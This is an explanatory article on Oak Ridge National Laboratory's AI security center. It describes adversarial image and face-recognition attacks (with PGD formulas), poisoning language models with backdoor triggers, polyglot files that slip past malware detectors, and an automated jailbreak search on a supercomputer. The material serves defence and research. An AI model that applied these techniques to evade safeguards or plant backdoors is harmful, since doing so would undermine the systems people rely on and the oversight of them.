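# The Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: its work on attacks against AI systems

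## What is CAISER, and what does it mean by AI security?

The Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) is a research group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee. Its staff study how attackers can make AI systems fail and how to find weak points before anyone depends on the systems. ORNL grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and is now one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit research organisation Battelle, manages the laboratory for the department's Office of Science. Other federal agencies, which the laboratories call sponsors, pay for particular projects there.

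ORNL presented the center as an extension of an existing laboratory programme, AI for Science and National Security. It would begin with four fields in which the laboratory was already strong: cybersecurity, biometrics (recognising people by their faces or bodies), geospatial intelligence (drawn from satellite images and maps) and nuclear nonproliferation. The first partners included research offices of the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security. The center officially launched in September 2023, according to ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*. Edmon Begoli, the founding director, had started setting it up early that year, well before President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Energy Department a part in testing AI.

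### The veterans' records

Begoli traces the idea to a medical project, which he described to defence reporters in April 2024 (Defense Writers Group, 2024). Around 2016 and 2017 he was a principal investigator on work for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which keeps a very large collection of biological samples and health data at ORNL. He believed the health records alone covered all 24 million veterans since 1999. Researchers were using the data to study cancers, heart disease and suicide prevention, and to build large machine-learning models.

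Someone then asked whether a finished model could be shared outside the laboratory. A model retains traces of its training data, and a skilled outsider can sometimes recover records from it. Nobody could tell Begoli's team how great that risk was, so the model stayed in the laboratory.

Begoli said that medical institutions also routinely downloaded models built elsewhere and ran them on their own patients. Such a model might identify a veteran as likely to die of prostate cancer and therefore as a candidate for surgery. The usual tests measure how often a model is right on ordinary cases, but they do not reveal whether someone has tampered with it to make it fail on chosen ones. Begoli gave the example of a face-recognition model. Developers check that it recognises him, but seldom check whether someone has built it to mistake him for a colleague at a chosen moment.

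This is Begoli's recollection, some seven years after the events. Research on corrupted training data was older and more widespread than he suggested when he said that perhaps two or three people were thinking about it in 2017. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, dates the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters to 2008. The veterans' project lacked a way to apply such research to a particular model and a particular decision, which is a smaller gap than a lack of research and a more believable reason for setting up a testing center.

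### Who runs it, and what it offers

At the launch, Begoli also headed ORNL's Advanced Intelligent Systems Section. Amir Sadovnik, another founder, is the center's research lead. His ORNL speaker biography, *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*, lists earlier posts as assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and at Lafayette College, and current projects on AI risk, adversarial AI and the weaknesses of large language models. Joel Brogan, a founding member, has led the laboratory's Multimodal Sensor Analytics group, which works on computer vision and biometrics. According to his ORNL staff profile, *Joel Brogan*, he also leads the testing team for BRIAR, a biometrics programme of IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services.

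Begoli was still director in the spring of 2026. ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, which announces a system that automatically attacks AI models on a supercomputer, gives him that title. Jamison (2026) reported the announcement on 25 March in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*. The laboratory has also advertised for a managing director, but ORNL's *Managing Director for CAISER* describes a business-development job that involves finding partners in defence, intelligence and homeland security, helping with proposals, and negotiating contracts. Applicants had to be able to obtain a high-level security clearance, which suggests that some of the center's work for its sponsors is classified.

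The center's web page as of 2026, ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, divides the work into four "pillars":

- End-to-end assessments, in which staff examine a model together with everything around it: the hardware and software, the sources of its data, the physical equipment it is connected to and the people who operate it.
- Testing at exascale. An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second, and ORNL has one, called Frontier. Testers who spread their attempts across its processors can probe a model in many ways at once.
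- Vulnerability research, meaning the search for new attacks and for defences against them. Photon comes under this heading, and so does Lantern, a workbench on which a user tries out attacks interactively.
- Very small models for "edge" devices, which do their computing on the spot instead of sending data to a distant server. The field's name for this is TinyML. The models can be small enough for a microcontroller, the kind of cheap chip that runs a sensor, and the center wants them to keep working under attack in places with little power or connectivity.

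The small-models pillar is an odd fit because it is mostly about building AI, while the others are about testing it. The choice of fields has also changed a little. Drones, vehicles and robots now have their own entry among the center's areas of expertise, while biometrics, one of the original four fields, appears only in a longer list of targets for vulnerability research. The laboratory calls CAISER the nation's "premier" center and says it offers insights "no other center can match", but these claims are advertising, since the laboratory doesn't compare it with any other center. The pillars are best read as a list of services, since their descriptions include no results.

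### What "AI security" covers

Begoli describes the field as a bridge between research on what AI systems can do and cybersecurity research, which protects networks and data from intrusion. ORNL includes two kinds of risk in the field, people misusing AI and people attacking AI systems, and the same model can raise both. For example, asking a language model to write malicious code is misuse, while disguising a file so that a malware detector lets it through is an attack.

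Sadovnik told the reporters that nearly all modern AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars, rests on deep neural networks, and he tied the new threats to four properties of those networks. They need so much data that their developers often do not own all of it, so a stranger may be able to alter some. They have billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can fully explain how these work together, so a network may rely on features that no person would think to protect. They can generate convincing text, images and code. They also make decisions, which raises the problem of alignment, or keeping a system's behaviour in line with what people want. Sadovnik said the center was not ignoring alignment, but that it was not the main focus.

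The center studies the security of AI systems by attacking them. Begoli calls this red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, because his audiences know the term from cybersecurity, but he prefers "AI vulnerability research". He says staff search the scientific literature for reported weaknesses, try to reproduce them, and turn the ones they can reproduce into experiments against working models. Reproducing them matters because some published attacks, in his words, only "semi-work". A student may have needed a dissertation, for example, and the exploit fails under other conditions.

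There is a good reason to work by experiment. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that most defences have come into use because they seem to work. A defence of that kind is only as good as the attacks people have tried on it. (The literature that the staff have to comb is large, though how large is unclear. Begoli put it at 340,000 papers on adversarial AI. Vassilev and colleagues counted a little over 11,000 on the preprint server arXiv from 2021 to July 2024. The two figures need not cover the same ground, but a gap that wide is a reason to treat numbers from a live interview with caution.)

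### The vocabulary of attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks partly by whether they happen while a model is learning from data or after it is put to use.

An evasion attack comes after. The attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input so that the model misjudges it. Tape on a road sign is the usual example; ORNL's launch announcement mentions research in which a few small pieces of black tape made a stop sign unrecognisable to a car's autopilot. The change to the input is called the perturbation. If f is the model and x the original input, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

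f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ no greater than ε.

The limit ε keeps the altered input close to the original, ideally so close that a person would not notice the change. Researchers measure the size of the change in different ways, so a value of ε means little unless the measure is known. One measure is the largest change to any single pixel. Another is the number of pixels changed, which suits the tape better because tape alters a small area drastically.

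Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Begoli's example was a detector that learns to tell harmless PDF files from ones carrying malware. An attacker with access to the harmless training files adds a particular phrase to many of them, and the detector learns that files with this phrase are safe. When the attacker later puts the phrase into a malicious PDF, the detector lets it through. In the taxonomy this is a backdoor attack, which is unusual in that the attacker has to control both some of the training data and the input at the time of the attack. It would also qualify as "clean-label" because the doctored files are harmless and correctly labelled, so an inspector looking for mislabelled files would find none.

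An attacker may need to control very little of a model's training data. Sadovnik cited research in which buying expired websites, and so controlling as little as 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the data, was enough to cause trouble in language models. Begoli added that developers often build a model by adjusting an earlier one, repeating this six or seven times, and that a corruption at the start can survive to the end. He thought it very hard to detect afterwards, so he wanted some form of certification for data before training begins.

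Privacy attacks extract information that the model's owners meant to keep private. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers training records, and the veterans' models stayed at ORNL because of this fear. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training set, but that can also be damaging. Anyone who learns that a man's file was used to train a model of prostate-cancer patients has learned something about his health. Encrypting the data during training does not remove the danger, because the attacker works from the finished model, often just by sending it queries and studying the answers.

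The other main distinction is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can see inside the model, as when a tester downloads an openly available one and reads its parameters. A black-box attacker can't see inside, and might only be able to send questions to a commercial chatbot and read its replies. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, requiring that the attacker also know the training data, and they call the cases in between "gray-box". By that definition, the tester with the downloaded model is usually working gray-box. The looser definition, which requires only access to the parameters, is simpler and is enough for most purposes.

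The distinction affects how to interpret an attack success rate, the share of attempts that give the attacker the desired result. Researchers run white-box tests to see how a system holds up in the worst case. An attacker who can only log in and use the system will usually do less well, but not always. Sadovnik told the reporters that attacks developed on one model carry over to others "very well", so an attacker may be able to develop an attack on a model they run themselves and then use it on one whose internals they can't access.

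These definitions come from the part of the taxonomy on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). Generative systems such as chatbots are also vulnerable to poisoning and privacy attacks, and to jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to do things it was trained to refuse. NIST (2026) has since issued a draft successor that focuses on attacks against AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

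### Whose work is it?

CAISER's staff hold other posts at the laboratory and work for other programmes, so a paper by one of them is not necessarily the center's work. Work is most clearly CAISER's when a paper's authors give the center as their affiliation or the laboratory credits the project to it. If CAISER staff appear among other ORNL authors and nothing else ties the work to the center, "ORNL work with CAISER participation" is a fairer description. Research from another ORNL programme should be credited to that programme, even if CAISER staff later give talks about it.

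Photon is clearly the center's work, since ORNL credits it to CAISER researchers. Lantern is too. The center lists the workbench among its own tools, and Begoli, Sadovnik and Brogan all co-wrote the paper *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025). The link is looser for ORNL's research on polyglot files, which are single files valid in two or more formats. Members of the center presented the subject at an AI summit they organised at the laboratory, so they work on it or at least follow it closely, but a talk does not make a published study the center's own. Brogan's role in BRIAR, an IARPA programme, indicates his expertise in biometrics, but the programme's results are not evidence of what CAISER has achieved.

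## How have its researchers fooled image recognition and malware detection?

Lantern runs evasion attacks on one image at a time. A user uploads an image, chooses a model and an attack, marks the area the attack may change, and adjusts the settings until the altered image fools the model and still looks normal. Young and colleagues described the workbench in February 2025, and ORNL funded it through its own research programme. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, the center's teams were using it to evaluate attacks, and Begoli expected it to shorten security assessments that take people months.

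Young and colleagues built Lantern because they think the usual way of measuring attacks doesn't reflect how an attacker works. Researchers who want to publish run an attack on a large set of images and report the average success rate. Someone trying to evade a face-recognition system has only one photograph to alter, and can try different settings on it, look at each result, and keep whichever fools the model with the least visible change.

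The argument is right about attackers. Suppose three settings each work on 40 of 100 test images. Each has a success rate of 40 percent, but if they don't all work on the same images, an attacker who tries all three will succeed on more than 40, and possibly all 100. Large experiments can measure this too, if testers count an image as vulnerable when any of the settings works on it. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to fixed settings than to large experiments. An agency deciding whether to rely on a model still needs a rate, because one fooled image shows only that the model can fail.

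Young and colleagues also write that non-experts lack tools for designing one-off attacks. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) had already used interactive visualisation to help people understand attacks on image classifiers. Lantern instead lets users make attacks against a model they supply. It takes the attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library with more than 30 evasion attacks. The center's contribution is mostly the interface, which builds controls by inspecting an attack's code, so adding a new attack takes only a few lines.

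### Projected gradient descent

Both of the worked examples for Lantern use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Young and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. A model's loss, L, is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large, in repeated small steps:

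x(t+1) = clip_ε [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

x(t) is the image after t steps, and y is its correct label. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss. This version of the attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The clip operation, which is the "projection" in the name, then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. To steer the model towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that answer's label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

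For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with ε set to 0.03 and α to 0.02. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the first step takes it to 0.52. The second would take it to 0.54, but the clip returns it to 0.53. Further steps can't move it outside the range from 0.47 to 0.53. A change that small in one pixel has little effect, but a colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 such values, and the attack can shift all of them at once in directions that raise the loss.

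In the first example, the user tries to make ResNet50, a standard image classifier, label a minivan as a sports car by changing the image only around the bumper. Young and colleagues write that the attack succeeded "since the model is classifying the altered image as a minivan". As printed, that describes a failure, because the original picture showed a minivan. They presumably meant "sports car", but the text gives no class scores to confirm this.

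Face recognition needs a different loss, because the model usually has no fixed list of labels. It turns each picture x into a list of numbers, g(x), and treats two pictures as the same person if their lists are close enough. The attacker therefore replaces the classification loss with a distance:

L = d( g(x), g(r) )

where r is a reference picture, such as the one on file. Raising this distance stops a person from matching their own record. Lowering it, with someone else's picture as r, makes them match that other person. The cap ε works as before.

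Young and colleagues tried PGD on ArcFace, a published face-recognition model. They judged that the default attack left noise that would look suspicious when ε was above 0.1. They then tuned the settings, including switching from an L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) to an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences), and described the result as "highly effective and subtle".

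It is unclear whether those distances measured the change to the picture or the gap between two faces, which affects what 0.1 means. If 0.1 were an L2 limit on the change to the whole picture, the change would be spread over tens of thousands of values and be invisible. The visible noise suggests that ε was a cap on the change to each pixel, in which case 0.1 is a tenth of the range from black to white.

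Both examples show how someone would use Lantern, but the article gives no success rates for them and no measure of how often tuning by hand beats the default. Both are also white-box attacks, since computing the gradient normally requires the model's parameters. An attacker without the parameters of a border agency's system would have to develop the picture on another model, and it might not fool the agency's system.

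### Passport photos and T-shirts

Begoli described an attack on such a border system in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Turning AI into something we can trust*. He recalled flying from Charlotte to Heathrow without anyone checking his passport. A scanner compared his face with the passport and let him through. He said the center had altered "the photo used in these scenarios" so that it still looked like him to a person, but the biometric system identified it as someone else.

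According to the article, Begoli and his colleagues demonstrated this "on a trip abroad", but Begoli himself described only passing through the airport in the ordinary way and, separately, altering a photo at the center. He did not say that anyone had presented the altered photo at a border. He also did not name the biometric system or say how many photos the team had tried or whether the hidden changes survived printing and scanning. He added that human traffickers already use the technique, but again gave no source.

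An adversarial patch, like the tape on the stop sign, changes only a small area but changes it drastically, and it can be a physical object. Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that Sadovnik had T-shirts with a logo that could confuse face-recognition systems. Sadovnik said the laboratory had shown how patches a person would barely notice could change what a vision system recognises, so that it might mistake a tank for a school bus or a person for a cat.

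He did not say whether anyone at ORNL had tried it with a tank. A printed patch also has to work from different angles, at different distances and in different light, and neither man said how often theirs did. Begoli also said that the laboratory had demonstrated malware altered so that an AI detector classified it as harmless. Published research makes all of these attacks plausible, but neither man cited a paper for ORNL's own versions, so these remain demonstrations described in interviews, with no known success rate.

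### Poisoned training data

In Begoli's example of data poisoning, an attacker plants a phrase in the harmless PDFs that a malware detector trains on. The detector learns to treat the phrase as a sign that a file is harmless, as it would with any pattern in its training data. Suppose a detector adds up points of evidence and blocks any file that scores above zero. A hidden script adds three points. Because the phrase appears only in harmless training files, training gives it a negative value, say minus four. A malicious PDF with both the script and the phrase scores minus one and gets through. Files without the phrase score as they did before, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the poisoning.

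ORNL's article also describes a cruder method, in which someone gives a cat detector pictures of dogs labelled as cats. The attacker must control the labels for this method, but not for the clean-label attack on the PDFs.

Begoli said in the same article that his team had carried out poisoning attacks and had recently published a paper on poisoning large language models so that they misclassified certain pieces of text. He did not give the paper's title or results.

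Sadovnik told the Defense Writers Group that, besides certifying data, developers can screen out unusual-looking examples before training or give less weight to sources they trust less. He didn't think they could stop taking in new data. Malware changes, and a detector trained only on old, trusted files soon falls behind. He called the defences an active area of research that was not yet mature.

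In April 2024, Sadovnik put the share of a language model's training data that an attacker must control at 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that using a percentage makes large models look safer than they are. Their team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

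The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Sadovnik's lower figure of 0.01 percent would have meant about 15,000 documents of the same length, so he overstated the number this attack needs by a factor of about 60.

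Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they adjusted finished models instead of training new ones. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The result applies to simple backdoors. Producing gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the safety training given to commercial chatbots. They also studied only language models, so 250 is not an estimate for Begoli's PDF detector. Still, their work undercuts the assumption that a huge training set dilutes poisoned examples.

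### Files with two formats

The research on polyglot files has by far the most published detail. These files get past malware detectors without any gradient or perturbation. A detector usually identifies a file's format first, then sends the file to an analysis designed for that format or compares it only with known malware of that format. If a file is both a picture and a program, and the first step identifies only the picture, the detector never examines the program and can miss it even if it is excellent at recognising malicious programs.

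Checking every file against every format would fix this weakness but slow the system down. The weakness has been known since at least 2012, when Jana and Shmatikov got ambiguous files past 20 of 36 malware detectors in tests cited by Koch's team at ORNL.

In an earlier ORNL experiment, described in *Beyond the Hype* (2020), Bridges, Oesch and colleagues sent 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious, through a simulated network guarded by four well-known commercial products. The vendors allowed the test on condition that nobody named them. Of the malicious files, 199 were polyglots that combined a malicious Java archive (a packaged Java program) with a picture, and none of the four products caught any of them. In the 2023 journal version, Bridges and colleagues say the Navy's information-warfare systems command funded the work.

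Share of malicious files caught in the test by Bridges and colleagues:

| Product | Never-before-seen Windows programs | Ordinary Java archives | Polyglots |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the computer, matching known signatures | 3.5% | 8.9% | 0% |
| On the computer, machine learning | 48.6% | 0% | 0% |
| On the network, without running the file | 39.5% | 24.9% | 0% |
| On the network, running the file in isolation | 55.3% | 20.9% | 0% |

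Machine learning clearly helped with new malware. None of the four products caught any of the 199 polyglots, but they were already poor at catching undisguised Java malware. The machine-learning product on the computer missed all of that too, so its failure on polyglots can't be attributed to the disguise. If the other three had detected polyglots at the same rates as ordinary Java malware, they would have caught roughly 18, 50 and 42, so their failure to catch any is good evidence that the disguise mattered. Bridges and colleagues inferred that detection depended on first determining the file type, but they could not look inside the products to confirm it.

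In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) then looked for such files in real attacks. Sadovnik is a co-author, but the paper lists only ORNL as his affiliation, and an intelligence-community laboratory paid for the work. It is therefore ORNL work with CAISER participation. Koch, Oesch and colleagues (2025) published the same results in a conference paper, *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files*, and also warned there that polyglots threaten websites that let users upload files to generative AI.

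Between November 2022 and January 2023, the team searched public reports on cyberattacks. They found 15 attack chains (sequences of steps from first contact to the attacker's goal) that used a polyglot, a file valid in more than one format. They obtained 30 samples. One chain spread IcedID, a banking trojan, through a file that showed the victim a harmless help window while code in its other format ran in the background. Another, linked to the North Korean group Lazarus, used a file that was also a valid picture.

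The survey shows that attackers use polyglots, but not how often, because it includes only attacks that someone noticed and wrote about. Its 30 samples are also not all independent cases. Ten belong to two closely related pieces of malware, Batloader and ZLoader, and another ten are pictures with hidden web-server scripts.

### How good is the polyglot detector?

Thirty samples are too few to train a model, so the team wrote a tool that generates polyglots from harmless files, imitating the combinations they had seen in real attacks. They have not released the tool because others could abuse it. They used its output to train PolyConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes and detects whether the file contains more than one format. It does not determine whether the file is malicious. A second version identifies the formats, so that a security system can send the file to every relevant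 detector.

Koch and colleagues compared PolyConv with five existing tools on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged files that really are polyglots) and recall (the share of polyglots that get flagged). PolyConv scored 99.20 percent, and the best existing tool scored 93.32 percent. PolyConv scored 99.47 percent at naming all the formats, while the existing tools scored at most 83.74 percent. The widely used tool *file* was extremely accurate at identifying the first format in a polyglot but poor at finding the second, which fits the explanation of why detectors fail. The best models in an earlier study, *Toward the Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2022), found about 95 percent of the polyglots in a different data set.

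The F1 comparison is less impressive than it looks because the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. A program that called every file a polyglot would have perfect recall and a precision of 95.5 percent, for an F1 of about 97.7. That is higher than the score of every existing tool in the comparison and within 1.5 points of PolyConv's.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks polyglots above ordinary files, is better evidence. PolyConv scored 0.99998, where random guessing would score about 0.955, so it does separate the two groups in this data. However, MalConv, the existing network that the team adapted, scored 0.99989 after the same training, so nearly all of the success came from training on polyglots rather than from the new design.

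PolyConv may not do as well on attackers' files, because the same tool made both the training and test polyglots. The team kept the source files separate, so the network could not succeed by remembering particular files. But it could have learned regularities in how the tool joins them, and attackers may join files differently. The obvious check was to run PolyConv on the 30 real samples, but Koch and colleagues report no score for that. Vitale (2025) notes that malware classifiers often perform poorly on families absent from their training data, and a polyglot detector could have the same problem with new combinations.

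Koch and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They cannot promise good results on formats outside the training data, and they had not thoroughly explored Microsoft Office files, which often carry malware. A very large file can also exceed what the network can read.

Detection would also be harder in real traffic because polyglots are rare there. If one file in 10,000 were a polyglot and a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary files, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each polyglot it caught. The test set has too few ordinary files to show this problem.

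In October 2025, a talk at the security conference hack.lu, *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats with ftguess*, presented another tool for this problem. According to its summary, polyglots could still fool widely used identification tools, so malware might go undetected.

Koch's team also tried a method for images that doesn't require detecting polyglots first. Their tool, ImSan, copies only what is needed to display an image into a new file and discards everything else, including any hidden content. The researchers checked a random sample of 392 image polyglots by hand and found that ImSan had disarmed all of them, so the true failure rate for files like these is probably below 1 percent.

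The sample came from the team's own generator, but that matters less for ImSan than for PolyConv, because ImSan doesn't have to recognise how someone joined the files. ImSan's main limit is that it handles only images. In the team's list of 30 real samples, 16 were disguised as pictures and the other 14 as Windows programs, installers or a help file, which are much harder to clean without breaking them. For such formats, Koch and colleagues recommend a detector like PolyConv, trained on a wider range of files than they used.

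## How does CAISER test language models, and what do the results show?

Photon tries many attacks and settings at once on the Frontier supercomputer, automating a search that a person using Lantern does by hand. ORNL's main example is the search for jailbreaks, which get past a language model's safety training. In the ORNL paper *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) conclude that organisations running language models on their own machines should treat safety training as a security measure as well as an ethical one.

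According to ORNL, Photon starts with a catalogue of attacks from the scientific literature and runs them against a chosen model. It then refines the attacks that work while continuing to search for other weaknesses. Its parallel workers share their results, so each can build on the others' findings. The cycle ends when the model's performance stops getting worse.

That stopping rule is clear enough for an image classifier, which gives more wrong answers under attack. But a jailbroken language model may write as well as ever, and its failure is complying with the request. Photon therefore needs a way to decide which answers count as failures. ORNL doesn't describe one, but it must be automatic, since nobody could read 60,000 answers an hour. If it wrongly counted 1 percent of refusals as successful attacks, it could report up to 600 false successes an hour, and the search would then favour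 the attacks it had misjudged. Even when the search stops because nothing improves, the model may have weaknesses it didn't find.

### The search behind Photon

Photon's search method comes from DeepHyper, software for choosing a neural network's hyperparameters. These are settings that developers fix before training, such as the number of neurons in a layer. One training run can take hours, so developers can't test every combination, and DeepHyper searches for the settings that make the network most accurate. Photon uses the method to find the attack settings that do a model the most damage.

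Egelé, Balaprakash and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization*, explain how DeepHyper decides what to test next. From the results so far, it builds a cheap statistical model that predicts a score μ(x) for any untried combination of settings x, along with a measure of its own uncertainty, σ(x). It draws a large random sample of untried combinations and tests the one with the highest value of

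UCB(x) = μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", and κ sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. For example, the search might predict that one attack setting will succeed 60 percent of the time, give or take 2 points, and another 45 percent of the time, give or take 15. With κ at 0, it picks the first, which is called exploitation. With κ at 2, the first scores 64 and the second 75, so it picks the second. This is called exploration, because the second is probably worse but could be much better. DeepHyper gives each processor its own κ, so some explore more than others. It also lowers each κ over time so that the search doesn't explore indefinitely, and periodically resets it so that the search doesn't settle too early.

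DeepHyper also has no central manager. In the usual design, each processor that finishes a test waits for one manager to suggest the next. Egelé and colleagues compared the two designs on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, by tuning a network that predicts how pairs of drugs affect cancer cells. With 40 processors, both designs kept them busy more than 90 percent of the time. With 1,920 processors, the manager fell behind after about ten minutes, when the first results came in, and never caught up. Less than 25 percent of the available computing time was spent on tests, and the search completed 6,055 of them. Without a manager, each processor ran its own search and read the others' results from shared storage. More than 95 percent of the computing time was then spent on tests, and the search completed 29,222.

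The extra tests improved the result less than one might expect. The table shows the error of the best network each method found, measured as 1 − R², where 0 is perfect prediction. It also includes random search, which picks settings without learning from earlier results.

| Processors | Random search | One manager | No manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.185 | 0.098 | 0.085 |
| 160 | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
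| 640 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| 1,920 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.079 |

With 40 processors, random search left more than twice the error of DeepHyper's method. With 1,920, random search came fairly close to DeepHyper's method and slightly beat the managed search. Egelé and colleagues call the results on quality inconclusive because they did not repeat the runs. Still, the pattern makes sense, because random search improves with more guesses. To show that Photon's coordination helps it find jailbreaks, ORNL would need to compare Photon with random search over the same attacks on the same number of processors.

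### What Photon's figures measure

ORNL does not appear to have published a technical paper on Photon. According to the announcement, Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on Frontier and keeps utilisation above 95 percent across 1,920 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing for AI.

The second figure may not be a measurement of Photon. Egelé and colleagues had reported the same utilisation on the same number of GPUs, and the announcement repeats their phrase "without loss of computational efficiency". Their GPUs were in Polaris, as ORNL said when the paper won an award. They used all 1,920 GPUs that Polaris had available for ordinary jobs, but on Frontier that number is arbitrary. ORNL may have repeated the test at the same scale, or someone may have copied the old result into the announcement and changed the name of the computer. Jack Hutchins, an ORNL engineer quoted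 in the announcement, talks about 95 percent utilisation as something the team achieved, which supports the first explanation, but it is hard to tell without a paper.

Frontier has 37,632 GPUs, so 1,920 is about 5 percent of the machine, or about half that if ORNL is counting the two halves of each GPU separately, as Frontier's users often do. For example, *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data* (2026), which used DeepHyper on Frontier for materials science, counts eight GPUs per node instead of four.

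If both figures describe the same run, each GPU handled about 31 prompts an hour, or one every two minutes. This rate is hard to judge because the announcement doesn't name the target model. It would be slow for a small language model, but a large one can occupy several GPUs, and scoring the answers also takes time.

Both figures measure how much work the system gets through. A system could send 60,000 prompts an hour at full utilisation even if the target refused every one. ORNL gives no success rate for Photon and does not compare it with another automated method.

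ORNL says human red teams could need years to get similar results. At one prompt a minute, one person would need 1,000 hours to send 60,000 prompts, or about six months of full-time work, and ten people would need two and a half weeks. At five minutes a prompt, one person would need about two and a half years. "Years" is therefore possible only for one slow tester who has to send the same number of prompts. A skilled tester reads each refusal and changes approach, and might find a jailbreak in far fewer attempts. It would be more useful to compare how many distinct, working jailbreaks each side finds in the same model and what each one costs, but ORNL doesn't report those figures.

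*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), by other researchers, provides this kind of evidence for a similar search. It tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 language models, using a program that learned from each attempt which jailbreak to try next. The researchers scored about 12 million answers, which would take Photon more than eight days at its stated rate. On models with strong safety training, the program raised the attack success rate by around 40 percent over the strongest single jailbreaks. The best choice varied with the model and the situation, and was often not one an attacker would have guessed. These results support the idea behind Photon, that an automated search can make published attacks more successful, but they don't measure how well Photon does this. In other work from 2026, an AI agent devised new attack algorithms that outperformed an automated search over the settings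 of existing ones.

### Language models that write attacks

In 2024, the center had proposed using AI to create attacks on a different target. Srinivasan, Mahbub and Sadovnik argue in *Advancing NLP Security by Leveraging LLMs as Adversarial Engines* (2024) that language models could write attacks on text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. All three list CAISER as their affiliation.

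Text is harder to alter unnoticed than an image because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by such a small amount. Older attacks swap words or characters until the classifier makes a mistake, and the result often reads like nonsense. These attacks also tend to fail on classifiers other than the one they were made for. Srinivasan and colleagues expect language models to help with both problems because the models write fluently and were trained on text about many subjects. They envision a language model that proposes an altered text, receives feedback on whether it fooled the classifier, and tries again.

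They start from a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which used language models to replace individual words. They would extend the method to "patches", passages that make a classifier err when inserted into ordinary text, and to perturbations that work on many texts. They also want attacks that produce a chosen wrong answer or also work on other classifiers. Developers could then make classifiers harder to fool by training them on the results.

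The paper reports no experiment. Srinivasan and colleagues predict that such attacks could be "indistinguishable" from human writing, but the only direct support they cite is for swapping single words. They acknowledge that the method might require too many resources or produce examples that work on only one model or data set, and that people could misuse it for disinformation.

Later work supports the general idea better than the specific proposal. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that automatically generates attack prompts and checks how a target language model responds. But an attacker talking to a chatbot doesn't usually have to preserve the meaning of an existing text. A proper test of the 2024 proposal would compare its patches with older attacks on the same classifiers and ask human readers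 whether they noticed anything odd.

### Identifying a hidden model

If the best jailbreak depends on the model, an attacker will want to know which model a service runs on, and companies often don't disclose this. Identifying the model from the service's answers is called fingerprinting. *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) studies both how to do it and how to prevent it. All three list only ORNL as their affiliation, and nothing in the paper ties it to CAISER, so it is best described as ORNL work.

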